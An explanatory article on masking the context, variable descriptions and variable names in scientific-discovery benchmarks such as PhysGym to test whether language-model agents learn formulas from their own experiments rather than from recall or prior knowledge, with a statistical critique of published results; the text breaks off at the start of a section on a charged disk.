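# Hiding context, descriptions and variable names to test whether AI agents learn from experiments

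## Recall, domain knowledge and evidence as sources of a correct answer

Masking tests whether an AI system learns from evidence (data that comes with a task or that the system gathers itself). An evaluator takes a scientific problem and withholds or replaces words that could reveal what it is about, while leaving the relation between the quantities unchanged. These words may be the context (the text that describes the situation), the variable descriptions (what each quantity measures, often with its unit) or the variable names (such as m for mass). If the system still finds the relation, it probably found it in the data. If it now fails, it had been getting something from the words, and further tests are usually needed to identify what.

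Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with a pendulum in *PHYSGYM*, a benchmark that hides such information in stages. For small swings, the period T depends on the length L and the strength of gravity g: T = 2π√(L/g). A model that reads the words "length" and "gravity" can write this formula down without experimenting, because it is common in physics textbooks. If the length is instead called var_1 and gravity var_2, and pendulums are never mentioned, the physics is the same but the model has to experiment. Using neutral names consistently like this is called anonymisation. The model might set both variables to 1 and read an output of 6.28, then quadruple var_1 and see the output double. If it then returns var_1 to 1 and quadruples var_2, the output is half the original 6.28. Those three readings suggest 6.28·√(var_1/var_2), and a few more at other values would test the guess.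 A model that knows physics may also notice that 6.28 is approximately 2π and suspect a pendulum, so anonymisation doesn't completely hide what the problem is about.

### Agents, budgets and equation discovery

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and in the process it has learned a good deal of science. This is its prior knowledge, which it has before it sees any of a task's own data. The model becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the model receives the task text and the record of past experiments, then writes new settings to try and its current guess at the formula. A simulator computes the outcomes, which are added to the record, and the next turn begins.

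In each experiment, the agent chooses a value for every variable it controls. It can run at most 100 experiments (its experiment budget). *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, allows ten. An agent limited to ten has to decide what is worth varying, whereas one with unlimited experiments could fill in a huge table without ever making that decision.

The task is called equation discovery. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as deriving, from a dataset and its scientific context, a hypothesis that captures the relation behind the data precisely and in a scientifically plausible form. Programs did this long before language models, mostly by mutating and recombining formulas and keeping the ones that fitted the data. Renaming a column makes no difference to such a program, but a language model can use the column's name as information, and sometimes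 the name is enough to identify the answer.

Scoring usually doesn't distinguish an answer the model remembered from one it worked out. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, check whether a formula fits the numbers and whether it is mathematically equivalent to the true one, and a remembered formula can pass both checks.

### Three routes to the right formula

A model may recall the answer, reproducing a specific formula or value that it stored in training. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, makes this possible. Shojaee and colleagues ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 well-known physics equations, and its error dropped sharply within the first few rounds of guessing. A real search ought to improve gradually, so they read the drop as memorisation. The drop does suggest that the data played little part, but a model that derived the formula quickly would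 produce much the same curve. *A-SR* (2026), which presents an equation-discovery system built on language models, makes the more cautious claim that exact recovery of a familiar equation can mix real search with a memorised form.

A model can also derive the answer by applying general knowledge of the field to the particular case. Newton's second law gives L·θ″ = −g·θ for a pendulum at a small angle θ, where θ″ is the angle's acceleration. This equation describes an oscillation of period 2π√(L/g), so a model that can solve it gets the formula without having seen it. Units alone determine the formula up to a constant factor, because √(L/g) is the only way to combine length L, in metres, and gravity g, in metres per second squared, into seconds. One experiment then supplies the constant.

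That last case mixes derivation with induction, in which the agent gets its answer from the task's data. In pure induction, the agent doesn't know what var_1 represents. It proposes a form because the readings fit it, and drops that form if a new reading contradicts it.

Recall is hard to tell from derivation, even when contamination is likely. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose chemistry datasets from before 2018, which were probably in the models' training data. They found no evidence that any of the nine models reproduced stored values verbatim. Yet even without examples to learn from, the largest models predicted how well compounds dissolve in water, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9 between predicted and measured values. The most likely explanation is that these models had learned how solubility depends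 on molecular structure. Such domain knowledge can produce a good score without memorised values or evidence from the task.

Deriving an answer from known theory is a legitimate way to solve a problem. Physicists calculate before they measure, and it would make little sense to time pendulums for a week rather than solve a two-line equation. Derivation can even produce something new, since people often fail to see what their own theories imply, and most discovery in mathematics is of this kind. But discovery here means learning from experiments something that the agent's existing theory did not supply. A derived formula is only as good as the theory and the description that went into it. If the pendulum hangs in a magnetic field that nobody mentioned, the agent will derive the same formula as before, which is now wrong, and only the readings can correct it. An evaluator who wants to know how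 an agent will do where theory is missing or mistaken therefore learns little from problems that theory already solves.

### Masking as a change of prior

One line of probability theory keeps these routes in order:

p(h | D, c) ∝ p(D | h) · p(h | c)

h is a hypothesis, meaning a candidate formula, D is the data, and c is the text the agent gets to read. The left side is the probability that a rational agent gives to h after seeing D and c. On the right, p(D | h) is the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if h were true, and p(h | c) is the prior, which is how plausible h is based on the text alone. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the product for every candidate and scales the results to add up to one. Masking changes c. For a fixed set of readings, it leaves p(D | h) unchanged, so it would affect an ideal reasoner only through p(h | c).

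Suppose an agent must decide whether a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length or in direct proportion to it. Timing is noisy, so we assume that each reading is three times as probable under the true law as under the false one. An agent that reads "pendulum length" starts 95% sure of the square-root law, or at odds of 19 to 1, while an agent that reads var_1 starts at 1 to 1. Each reading then multiplies those odds by three if the square-root law is true and divides them by three if it is false. The table gives the probability that each agent assigns to the square-root law.

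| Readings so far | Square root true, names shown | Square root true, names hidden | Proportional law true, names shown | Proportional law true, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 75% | 86.4% | 25% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 90% | 67.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 41.3% | 3.6% |

When the textbook law holds, the names help an agent slightly less than three readings would. After three readings, both agents give the right answer and earn the same score, although the agent that knows about pendulums could have answered without any. A small gap between masked and unmasked scores therefore does not show that prior knowledge had no effect, because the budget may have allowed enough readings for the masked agent to catch up. When the unfamiliar law holds, the same prior slows the agent down. The agent that knows about pendulums needs three readings before it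 favors the correct law, while the other needs one.

The columns for the unfamiliar law follow the curve σ(a − kb), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a is the strength of the prior (here ln 19, about 2.9), b is the weight of one reading (ln 3, about 1.1) and k is the number of readings against the familiar law. Hiding the names sets a to zero. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to the predictions of five language models and found that the strength of the prior differed widely between them.

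There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to behave roughly this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) argues that a model trained on long, coherent documents has to infer the hidden concept behind a text to continue it, and that it treats the examples in a prompt the same way. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, a statistical test did not reject the curve for any of the five models, though one, DeepSeek-V3.2, fitted it poorly. For the other four, a contradicting example had about the same effect with names as without, as expected if hiding the names changed only the prior. Those tasks had two inputs and simple formulas, so the result may not hold for a long masked problem with ten variables.

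Recall and derivation both enter the formula through p(h | c), and masking weakens them together, so it cannot show which one a model had been using. To distinguish them, an evaluator also has to change the problem. Busch and colleagues flip the sign of the target values and rescale them, so that a memorised number no longer fits but knowledge of which molecules dissolve well remains useful. Shojaee and colleagues take familiar equations and solve them for a different variable. For the pendulum, that would mean asking for gravity, g = 4π²L/T², a less familiar formula that is easy to derive for anybody who can do the algebra.

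### Masking also changes the data

So far D has been fixed. An agent that runs its own experiments chooses its data, and it chooses partly on the basis of the text. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the settings it tries and y₁, y₂ and so on for the outcomes. Then

p(h | D, c) ∝ p(h | c) · p(y₁ | x₁, h) · p(y₂ | x₂, h) · …

The text c now enters twice, explicitly in the prior and indirectly through the choice of every x. In the two-law example, suppose both candidate laws predict the same period at a length of one metre. If an agent takes all its readings at that length, the odds between the two laws will not change, however many readings it takes.

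Giving an agent more text does not always improve its choices. An agent that reads "gravity" may set it to 9.8, its value on Earth, in every experiment and so learn nothing about how the period depends on it. Chen and colleagues saw similar behavior in an electrostatics problem, where a Gemini model that could read what each variable meant set a physical constant to its true value, which did not help it find the formula. Hiding text can also cause problems. In another of their tasks, light strikes a moving mirror and the agent must find the mirror's final speed. With the context hidden, Gemini at first tried light energies so small for the mirror's mass that the speed seemed never to change, and it was slow to abandon that conclusion. *BoxingGym* runs its agents with and without background information to see whether knowledge guides exploration or narrows it.

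In an interactive task, masked and unmasked scores can differ because the agent has a weaker prior, because it runs worse experiments, or both. One way to separate these causes is to stop the agent from choosing its experiments. Ma and colleagues did this by giving the model the same examples in the same order whether or not it saw the names. This isolates the effect of the prior but no longer tests whether the agent can experiment.

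### Renamed planning puzzles

Planning researchers were disguising problems long before they had language models to test. In 1998 Drew McDermott put renamed puzzles into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs worked in any domain. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, did the same with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks one at a time. Their Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so that "pickup" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The two versions are identical to a standard planning program, according to *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that includes them. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 plain puzzles, one of the 600 with misleading words and none with random strings. Later models were trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati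 (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that one of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used 360 new and much harder tasks from eight kinds of puzzle. Random strings reduced the number GPT-5 solved from 205 to 152, but the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231.

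These puzzles state all their rules in the prompt, so they test how much a model relies on familiar words, not whether it can learn rules from experiments. Results also depend heavily on the choice of replacement words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B with fifteen vocabularies, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. A high score on renamed puzzles does not prove that memory played no part. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. However, on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after renaming.

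## PhysGym's four levels of disclosure and what each one tests

In PhysGym, the benchmark behind the pendulum example, the agent has to find the rule itself, whereas the renamed planning puzzles came with all their rules. Chen and colleagues run it at four levels, from L1, where the agent reads the whole problem, to L4, where it sees only var_1, var_2 and so on. The published scores show clearly that some models relied on the problem's context, but they give much weaker evidence that any relied on the variable names.

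### Problems, experiments and grading

The 97 problems come from *PHYBench* (2025), a set of 500 original physics problems written to avoid contamination and ranging from high-school to Physics Olympiad difficulty. Chen and colleagues selected problems whose answer is a formula linking one quantity to several others. Thirty-nine are in mechanics, 31 are in electricity, and the rest are in thermodynamics, optics, modern physics and a few advanced topics. Language models helped turn each problem into a structured record, and experts checked and corrected the records by hand.

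| Field of the record | Content | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| context | The text of the problem, about 950 characters on average | Everything at L1, nothing afterwards |
| input_variables | The quantities the agent can set, with symbols, descriptions and units | Depends on the level |
| output_variable | The same details for the quantity it measures | Depends on the level |
| dummy_variables | Quantities that appear in the text but not in the formula | Only their mention in the context |
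| equation | The true formula | Nothing |
| python_code | A program that computes the outcome and checks that the numbers are valid | Only the outcomes |
| solution | A step-by-step derivation | Nothing |

The text of the problem about light striking a moving mirror includes a dummy variable, the mirror's area, which has no effect on the final speed. The agent can set only the input variables, so it can tell from the list of variables which quantities matter. Scientists usually have to find that out for themselves, but the agent gets this help even at L4.

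In every turn, the agent sees the task text, the record of past experiments and its remaining budget. It sends back new experiments, its current formula and whether to test that formula. The simulator computes the outcomes from the true equation, so they contain no measurement noise. Successful runs used only 7 to 21 of the 100 allowed experiments on average, depending on the model and level.

A "yes" triggers what Chen and colleagues call an oracle test. The agent learns how well its formula fits and whether it is equivalent to the true one, and can use both facts in the next turn. The stated limit is one test, but successful runs averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so some agents must have had more than one. An agent can therefore learn at once that a formula is wrong even though it fits every reading, whereas a physicist, who has no such test, would find out only when new data contradicted it.

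SymPy, a program that does algebra, grades the agent's formula by checking whether it is mathematically equivalent to the true one. SymPy sometimes fails to parse a model's notation, such as np.pi for π, so a language model also judges equivalence. A problem counts as solved if either check succeeds, so a lenient language model would inflate the scores. Chen and colleagues also measure how closely each formula fits the readings, but a good fit alone doesn't count as a solution.

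### One problem at four levels

In one of the problems, a thin tube spins horizontally around a point O that holds an electric charge Q. Inside the tube is a ball of mass m and charge q, attached to O by a spring with a natural length of L/4. The tube spins faster and faster until the ball sits in balance at distance L from O. At that moment the driving torque stops, and the charge at O flips from Q to −Q. The ball's new balance point is at distance L/2, and the task is to find how fast the tube turns when the ball is there. With k for Coulomb's constant, which sets the strength of electric forces, the answer is

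ω = 4·√(13kqQ / (23mL³))

**L1: everything shown.** The agent can derive this without a single experiment. Write s for the stiffness of the spring and ω₀ for the speed of rotation when the torque stops. Balancing the forces at the two distances gives

¾sL − kqQ/L² = mω₀²L

¼sL + 4kqQ/L² = ½mω²L

With no torque, angular momentum stays constant, so ω₀ = ω/4. Eliminating s and ω₀ gives the formula above. L1 therefore mainly tests whether the model can solve a physics problem, and Chen and colleagues likewise describe it as a reasoning task with experiments available. Since the problems were new, a correct answer at L1 is more likely to come from derivation than from recall.

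**L2: context hidden.** The words "Unknown context." replace the story. The agent no longer knows about the spring, the flipped charge or the distances L/4 and L/2, so it cannot derive the numbers 13 and 23. But it still has the descriptions and units, and these go a long way. The quantity kqQ/(mL³) has the unit 1/s², so its square root has the unit of a rotation speed. Units cannot tell the two charges apart, which means that dimensional analysis gives

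ω = √(kqQ / (mL³)) · F(q/Q)

where F is an unknown function. The agent started with an unknown function of five variables and now has an unknown function of one. Coulomb's law contains the product of the charges, which suggests that F is just a constant. A few experiments can confirm that and give its value, 3.00724. L2 therefore tests whether a model can combine partial theory with measurement.

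The descriptions also contain some of the story. In this problem they mention a small ball and a thin tube, and in the mirror problem they give the range of speeds that the simulator allows. Hiding the descriptions later removes these details along with the units.

**L3** also replaces the vari ​​ables' descriptions with meaningless ones, but the agent still sees the symbols k, q, Q, m, L and ω. Anyone who has studied physics will suspect that q and Q are charges and m is a mass. But k is also the usual symbol for the stiffness of a spring, so an agent may start from √(k/m), the standard formula for a mass on a spring. Dimensional analysis now works only if the agent guesses the units correctly from the symbols.

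**L4: names hidden too.** Only var_1 to var_5 remain. The agent can still solve this particular problem quickly by assuming that the formula is a product of powers:

ω = C · var_1^a · var_2^b · var_3^c · var_4^d · var_5^e

Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation with six unknowns. One baseline experiment and one change to each variable are enough to solve it, and a few more readings would test the assumption. This method doesn't work for the mirror problem, because its formula adds and subtracts terms inside a fraction. Chen and colleagues describe L4 as interactive equation discovery in which the only prior knowledge left to the agent is the assumption that the equation comes from physics. The prompt makes this obvious, since it refers to "physical quantities" and includes a worked example about a spring.

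The same problem shows how strict the grading is. At L2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered with 3.0072·√(|kqQ|/(mL³)). The constant is right to about one part in 80,000, yet Chen and colleagues list the problem as solved only at L3 and L4. The rounding or the absolute-value bars may have caused the rejection. An agent that derives its formula gets exact constants automatically, but one that fits the constant has to notice that 3.00724 squared is 9.04348, or 9 + 1/23, and work back to the fraction. This makes the masked levels harder for a reason that has little to do with whether the agent learned the law from its experiments. The difficulty can be overcome, since two other models solved this problem at L3 and L4.

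### Success rates

Chen and colleagues ran three models at all four levels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini reason at length before they answer, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without extended reasoning. The table shows how many of the 97 problems each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | L1: everything shown | L2: context hidden | L3: descriptions also hidden | L4: names also hidden |
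|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 (66%) | 48 (49%) | 35 (36%) | 30 (31%) |
| o4-mini | 61 (63%) | 40 (41%) | 31 (32%) | 27 (28%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (23%) | 20 (21%) | 21 (22%) | 12 (12%) |

All three models solved about half as many problems at L4 as at L1. Flash still solved 30 problems at L4, where it had no story, descriptions or familiar symbols. A model probably couldn't get many exact formulas under those conditions without using the readings, although it might occasionally recognise a problem from the shape of the data.

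The models had more trouble with problems that had more input variables. The average problem has 4.7 inputs, and Chen and colleagues grouped the problems into those with 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and at least 10. Hiding the variable names made little difference on problems with 4–6 inputs but substantially reduced success on those with 7–9. On problems with at least 10, Flash and o4-mini succeeded only at L1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend on prior knowledge for complex problems because they cannot design effective experiments.

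That is plausible, because trying just two values of each of ten variables in every combination would take 1,024 experiments, ten times the number allowed, so an agent has to choose its experiments well. But formulas with more variables also tend to be longer, and an agent could collect good data and still fail at the algebra. Giving it a well-designed set of readings would help to distinguish poor choice of experiments from poor algebra. The group with ten or more inputs is also probably small, given the average, so a few problems could determine its result.

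Chen and colleagues later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash. It did significantly better than Flash at L1 and L2, but about the same at L3 and L4. Taken at face value, this suggests that a model can get better at physics without getting better at learning an unfamiliar law from experiments.

All four models date from the first half of 2025, and Chen and colleagues published the benchmark at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Newer models may also have trained on *PHYBench* itself, so a high score at L1 today could include recalled answers and would be harder to interpret than Flash's was.

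### Which differences are larger than chance

Another 97 problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. For the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from a separate set of 97 problems, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/97 + p₂(1 − p₂)/97 )

For Flash, the difference between the L1 and L4 scores has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The score fell by 35 points, or about five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Between L3 and L4, the score fell by only 5 points, which is less than the standard error of 6.8. Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors before taking it seriously. The next table gives the change in the number of problems solved at each step, with its size in standard errors in brackets.

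| Text removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (L1 to L2) | −16 (2.4) | −21 (3.1) | −2 (0.3) |
| Descriptions (L2 to L3) | −13 (1.9) | −9 (1.3) | +1 (0.2) |
| Names (L3 to L4) | −5 (0.8) | −4 (0.6) | −9 (1.7) |
| All three (L1 to L4) | −34 (5.2) | −34 (5.2) | −10 (1.9) |

By this measure, hiding the context is the only single step that clearly matters, and only for the two reasoning models. Hiding the descriptions probably matters for Flash. All three models did somewhat worse when variable names were hidden, which hints at a real effect, but no model's drop is large enough to be convincing by itself.

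Chen and colleagues interpret Claude's drop from L3 to L4 as high sensitivity to variable names. Claude solved nine fewer problems at L4 than at L3, and Flash solved five fewer. Chance could easily produce a difference of four problems, so these results don't establish that Claude is more sensitive than Flash.

The same caution applies to the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. With 97 problems and this formula, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 19 points. Pro could be ten points better than Flash at learning from experiments and still look "comparable" at L3 and L4.

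#### Comparing the same problems

The formula above assumes that the agents faced different problems at each level. In fact they faced the same 97, and a better test would use that. Some problems are so easy that a model solves them with or without names, and others are so hard that it fails both times. Neither kind helps to show what the names do. The informative problems are those where the result changes. Let b be the number that a model solves only with the names shown, and c the number that it solves only with the names hidden. If names make no difference, each of these b + c problems is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. This is McNemar's test. The corresponding standard error for the difference in success rates is

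√( b + c − (b − c)²/97 ) / 97

The same method works for the other steps. Without the context, Flash solves 16 fewer problems, so b − c = 16. If it solved no new problems at L2, then b is 16, c is 0 and the standard error is 3.8 points. If it lost 24 problems and solved eight new ones, the standard error is 5.6 points. Both are smaller than the 7.0 points from the unpaired formula, so the paired method would estimate the change more precisely from the same data.

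The test can't be run from the published totals, because they give b − c but not b and c separately. Hiding the names gives b − c = 5 for Flash. The evidence for an effect would be strongest if Flash lost five problems and gained none, but five coins all land the same way 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Every other split with the same difference gives weaker evidence, so the Flash results cannot show a significant effect of names at that threshold. Claude's drop of nine would be significant if it solved at most four problems at L4 that it had failed at L3. Chen and colleagues report that Claude solved many problems only at particular levels, so it may not meet that condition.

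Their overlap charts contain other odd patterns. One model solved four problems at L1, L2 and L4 but not at L3, and solved three others at every level except L1, where it had the most information. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently, but some of it may be luck. Every rate in their table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 97, which suggests one attempt per problem at each level, and the models' settings left some randomness in their answers. A model that solves a problem half the time will get different results on two identical attempts half the time. Running L3 twice would show how many results change when the text stays the same, and only changes beyond that number would need to be explained by prior knowledge.

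#### Unequal room to reason

Claude was limited to 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, while Flash and o4-mini were allowed 50,000. Olympiad problems can take long derivations, and the lower limit would matter most at L1, where there is most to derive. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude gained little from the context because its ability to reason from complex prior knowledge is limited, but it may instead have had too few tokens to work through the problems.

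Claude's formulas also fitted its own readings worse when it had more information. Chen and colleagues think that it held on to its expectations and neglected the data, which would be a failure to learn from evidence. But a rushed derivation could produce the same pattern. Running Claude again with 50,000 tokens would help settle this. Until then, comparing Claude with the other two models can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the token limit.

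### A ladder and a full grid

Across the four levels, Chen and colleagues remove the context first, then the descriptions, and then the variable names. They therefore measure the effect of the names only when the agent has neither context nor descriptions, and the effect of the context only when it has both descriptions and names.

The order in which an evaluator removes descriptions and variable names can change the conclusion. Suppose a model without context solves 50% of problems when it can tell what the quantities are and 30% when it can't, and either the description "mass in kilograms" or the symbol m is enough for it to tell. If the evaluator removes the descriptions first, the score stays at 50%. Removing the names then lowers it by 20 points, so only the names seem to matter. If the evaluator removes the names first, the score drops only when the descriptions are removed, so only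 the descriptions seem to matter. Yet the two are equally useful to the model.

With three items that can each be present or absent, there are eight combinations, of which the ladder covers four.

| Context | Descriptions | Names | Level | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | Conventional | L1 | The whole problem |
| Shown | Shown | Neutral | – | The whole problem, with "mass var_4" for "mass m" |
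| Shown | Hidden | Conventional | – | The story and its symbols, but no list of units |
| Shown | Hidden | Neutral | – | The story with neutral symbols |
| Hidden | Shown | Conventional | L2 | Meanings, units and symbols |
| Hidden | Shown | Neutral | – | Meanings and units |
| Hidden | Hidden | Conventional | L3 | Symbols |
| Hidden | Hidden | Neutral | L4 | Only the readings and the knowledge that this is physics |

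S(C, D, N) is the success rate when the context (C), descriptions (D) and names (N) are each present (1) or absent (0). The ladder gives the effect of names as S(0,0,1) − S(0,0,0). The full grid gives three more estimates, such as S(0,1,1) − S(0,1,0), the effect of names when the agent can read the descriptions but not the context. Averaging all four gives the overall effect of names. The differences between them show whether the names and the other text substitute for each other, as in the imaginary model, or make each other more useful.

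The full grid takes 776 runs per model, compared with 388 for the ladder, but every run contributes to the estimate for all three items. Each overall effect compares 388 runs with 388 others, which would cut the standard error from about 7 points to about 3.5 if the runs were independent. The runs aren't fully independent because the same problems recur in every cell, so an evaluator should again compare results problem by problem.

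Some combinations are awkward to build. The story about the rotating tube mentions "a small ball with mass m", so it already contains the symbols and most of the descriptions. An evaluator who wants to show the story with neutral names has to rewrite it, and hiding the descriptions while the story is visible removes little except the units. This is a reasonable argument for removing the context first, as Chen and colleagues did. They also say that their four levels are only examples and that the platform allows other combinations. The most useful addition for the least work would be to hide the context, show the descriptions and use neutral names. This needs no rewritten stories and only 97 more runs per model. Comparing it with L2 would show whether a model still benefits from the symbol m once it has read "mass in kilograms".

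## How agents choose experiments when information is hidden

The score for a correct formula doesn't show how the agent found it, but the record of the run may, because it lists in order the settings the agent tried and the formulas it wrote. Chen and colleagues published averages from PhysGym's records and discussed three problems in detail. The averages give some evidence that agents rely more on their readings when they have less text. The three problems show more clearly what went wrong, and in two of them the likely cause differs from the one Chen and colleagues propose.

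### Experiments and formulas per solved problem

The table gives averages over the problems that each model solved, from L1 (everything shown) to L4 (only neutral names). The last row for each model is the number of formulas it wrote divided by the number of turns it took.

| Model | Measure | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experiments | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
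| | Different formulas | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| | Turns with a formula | 100% | 98% | 67% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Experiments | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| | Different formulas | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | Turns with a formula | 97% | 70% | 54% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Experiments | 7.5 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| | Different formulas | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| | Turns with a formula | 100% | 80% | 68% | 50% |

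Flash ran about twice as many experiments at L4 as at L1, and o4-mini nearly three times as many. Claude's number did not rise steadily. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two reasoning models switched from recognising problems to exploring them, and that Claude may have failed to explore more when it needed to.

The experiment counts are weak evidence for this. Agents are told to run new experiments in every turn, even if they already have the answer, and the prompt's worked example contains five. Flash averaged 4.7 per turn at L1. It may have derived many of those formulas and run the experiments only because it was told to.

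The counts also cover different problems at each level, because they include only the problems the agent solved. Flash solved 64 problems at L1 and 30 at L4. Suppose an agent solves 30 easy problems with 5 experiments each and 30 hard ones with 15 each, for an average of 10. Without the text, it needs 10 experiments for each easy problem and fails all the hard ones. The average is still 10, although the agent ran twice as many experiments on every problem it still solved. The bias can also go the other way, because runs that stop too early at L4 fail and drop out of the average, leaving the longer ones. Comparing the levels fairly would require the counts for problems solved at both, and preferably for the failures too.

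Claude's average number of experiments per problem at L4 is based on only 12 problems and about 131 experiments in total. If a single run had used 40 more experiments, the average would have been 14.3, the highest of Claude's four levels.

The share of turns with a formula is more informative. At L1, Flash and Claude wrote a formula in practically every turn, including the first, before they had any readings. At L4, they wrote none in a third to a half of their turns, presumably because the prompt lets an agent leave the formula blank when it has too little data. So these agents started from a formula and then checked it when they had the full text, but often collected readings first without it. This comparison has the same selection problem as the others, but selection is unlikely to explain why the agents wrote a formula before the first reading in nearly every solved problem at L1.

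Chen and colleagues also count how many different formulas an agent proposed, as a measure of how readily it changes its mind. They write that the count rises as information disappears, but in solved problems it falls for o4-mini and Claude. They suggest that Claude's count is low at L4 because it relied more on its own biases than on observations. But Claude wrote about 14 formulas for the 12 problems it solved there, so it solved at least ten with its first formula. With variables named only var_1 and var_2, it could hardly have guessed ten formulas without looking at the data. An agent can also have a low count because it experiments well, collecting enough readings to get the formula right the first time.

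### The same tasks with and without names

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, avoid the selection problem because their models solved every task in both versions. The tasks are logic puzzles in which a model sees examples and must find rules that cover all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Given a family tree and some pairs of people, it might have to find that X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. In the anonymised version, a name such as "parent" becomes p1 everywhere. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model proposes three candidate answers, a logic program tests them, and the model sees which examples the best one got wrong.

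All three models solved all 30 tasks with and without names, but they needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds without them. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 2.6 rounds instead of 1.7, GPT 5.4 Pro needed 1.9 instead of 1.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 needed 2.5 instead of 1.5. As in the pendulum calculation, the models made up for the missing names with a little more work.

The equal success rates depend on the limit of 20 rounds. One task, based on a game about guessing a secret rule, took the models between one and seven rounds with names and between 11 and 17 without. Under a limit of ten, every model would have failed the anonymised version. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores partly reflect their choice of tasks. All the tasks come from the test suite of an older program, which also solves every one.

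The models in this study received their examples at the start and didn't choose them. The number of rounds therefore measures how many attempts a model needs to find a rule, not whether it can pick a good experiment.

### A mirror that seems not to speed up

In PhysGym's problem 310, light of energy E strikes an ideal mirror of mass m from behind and pushes it forward. The mirror's speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is β₀ before and β₁ after. Every model that Chen and colleagues tested solved this problem only at L1.

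At L1, the agent can derive the answer in a few lines. With E′ for the energy of the reflected light and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), conservation of energy and momentum give

E + γ₀mc² = E′ + γ₁mc²

E + γ₀β₀mc² = γ₁β₁mc² − E′

Adding the two equations removes E′. Since γ(1 + β) equals √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), which we can call D(β), the result is

D(β₁) = D(β₀) + 2E/(mc²)

The light adds 2E/(mc²) to D. Because c² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ in standard units, this term is tiny for everyday values. The next table shows what the simulator should return for a one-kilogram mirror, assuming it uses Python's ordinary numbers, which carry about 16 digits.

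| Light energy | 2E/(mc²) | Final speed, starting from rest | Final speed, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 J | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 J | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.50000000000001 |
| 4.5 × 10¹⁶ J | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With one joule, the effect disappears entirely, because adding 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1 at this precision. With a thousand joules and a moving mirror, it appears in the fourteenth decimal place and looks like a rounding error. An agent that stays in this range will conclude that β₁ = β₀, as Gemini did at L2, and all its readings will support that conclusion. To see the full law, it needs about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. For a one-kilogram mirror, that is the energy of roughly eleven megatons of TNT. (It could also keep the energy at one joule and make the mirror extremely light.)

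Chen and colleagues don't mention an easier approach, which is to start the mirror at rest. A thousand joules then give a reading of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of zero. The reading doubles when the energy doubles and halves when the mass doubles. An agent that noticed this would know that E/m matters and could work out how large to make that ratio.

At L2 the agent still reads that the speeds are fractions of the speed of light, that E is the energy of photons and that m is the mass of a mirror. Chen and colleagues reasonably say that this should have suggested relativity and much larger values of E/m. At L4 the agent has only three numbers to set and no reason to make one of them 10¹⁶ times another. Hiding the text therefore removes the reason to run the decisive experiment as well as the means of deriving the formula. The agent then fails at choosing experiments, since nobody could learn the law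 from the readings that Gemini first collected.

### A charged disk measured at too few points

Chen and colleagues also measure how well an agent's best formula fits its past readings. For Flash and o4-mini, the fit gets only slightly worse from L1 to L4, while the number of solved problems falls by about half. Many of their wrong formulas at L4 must therefore have fitted the readings well.

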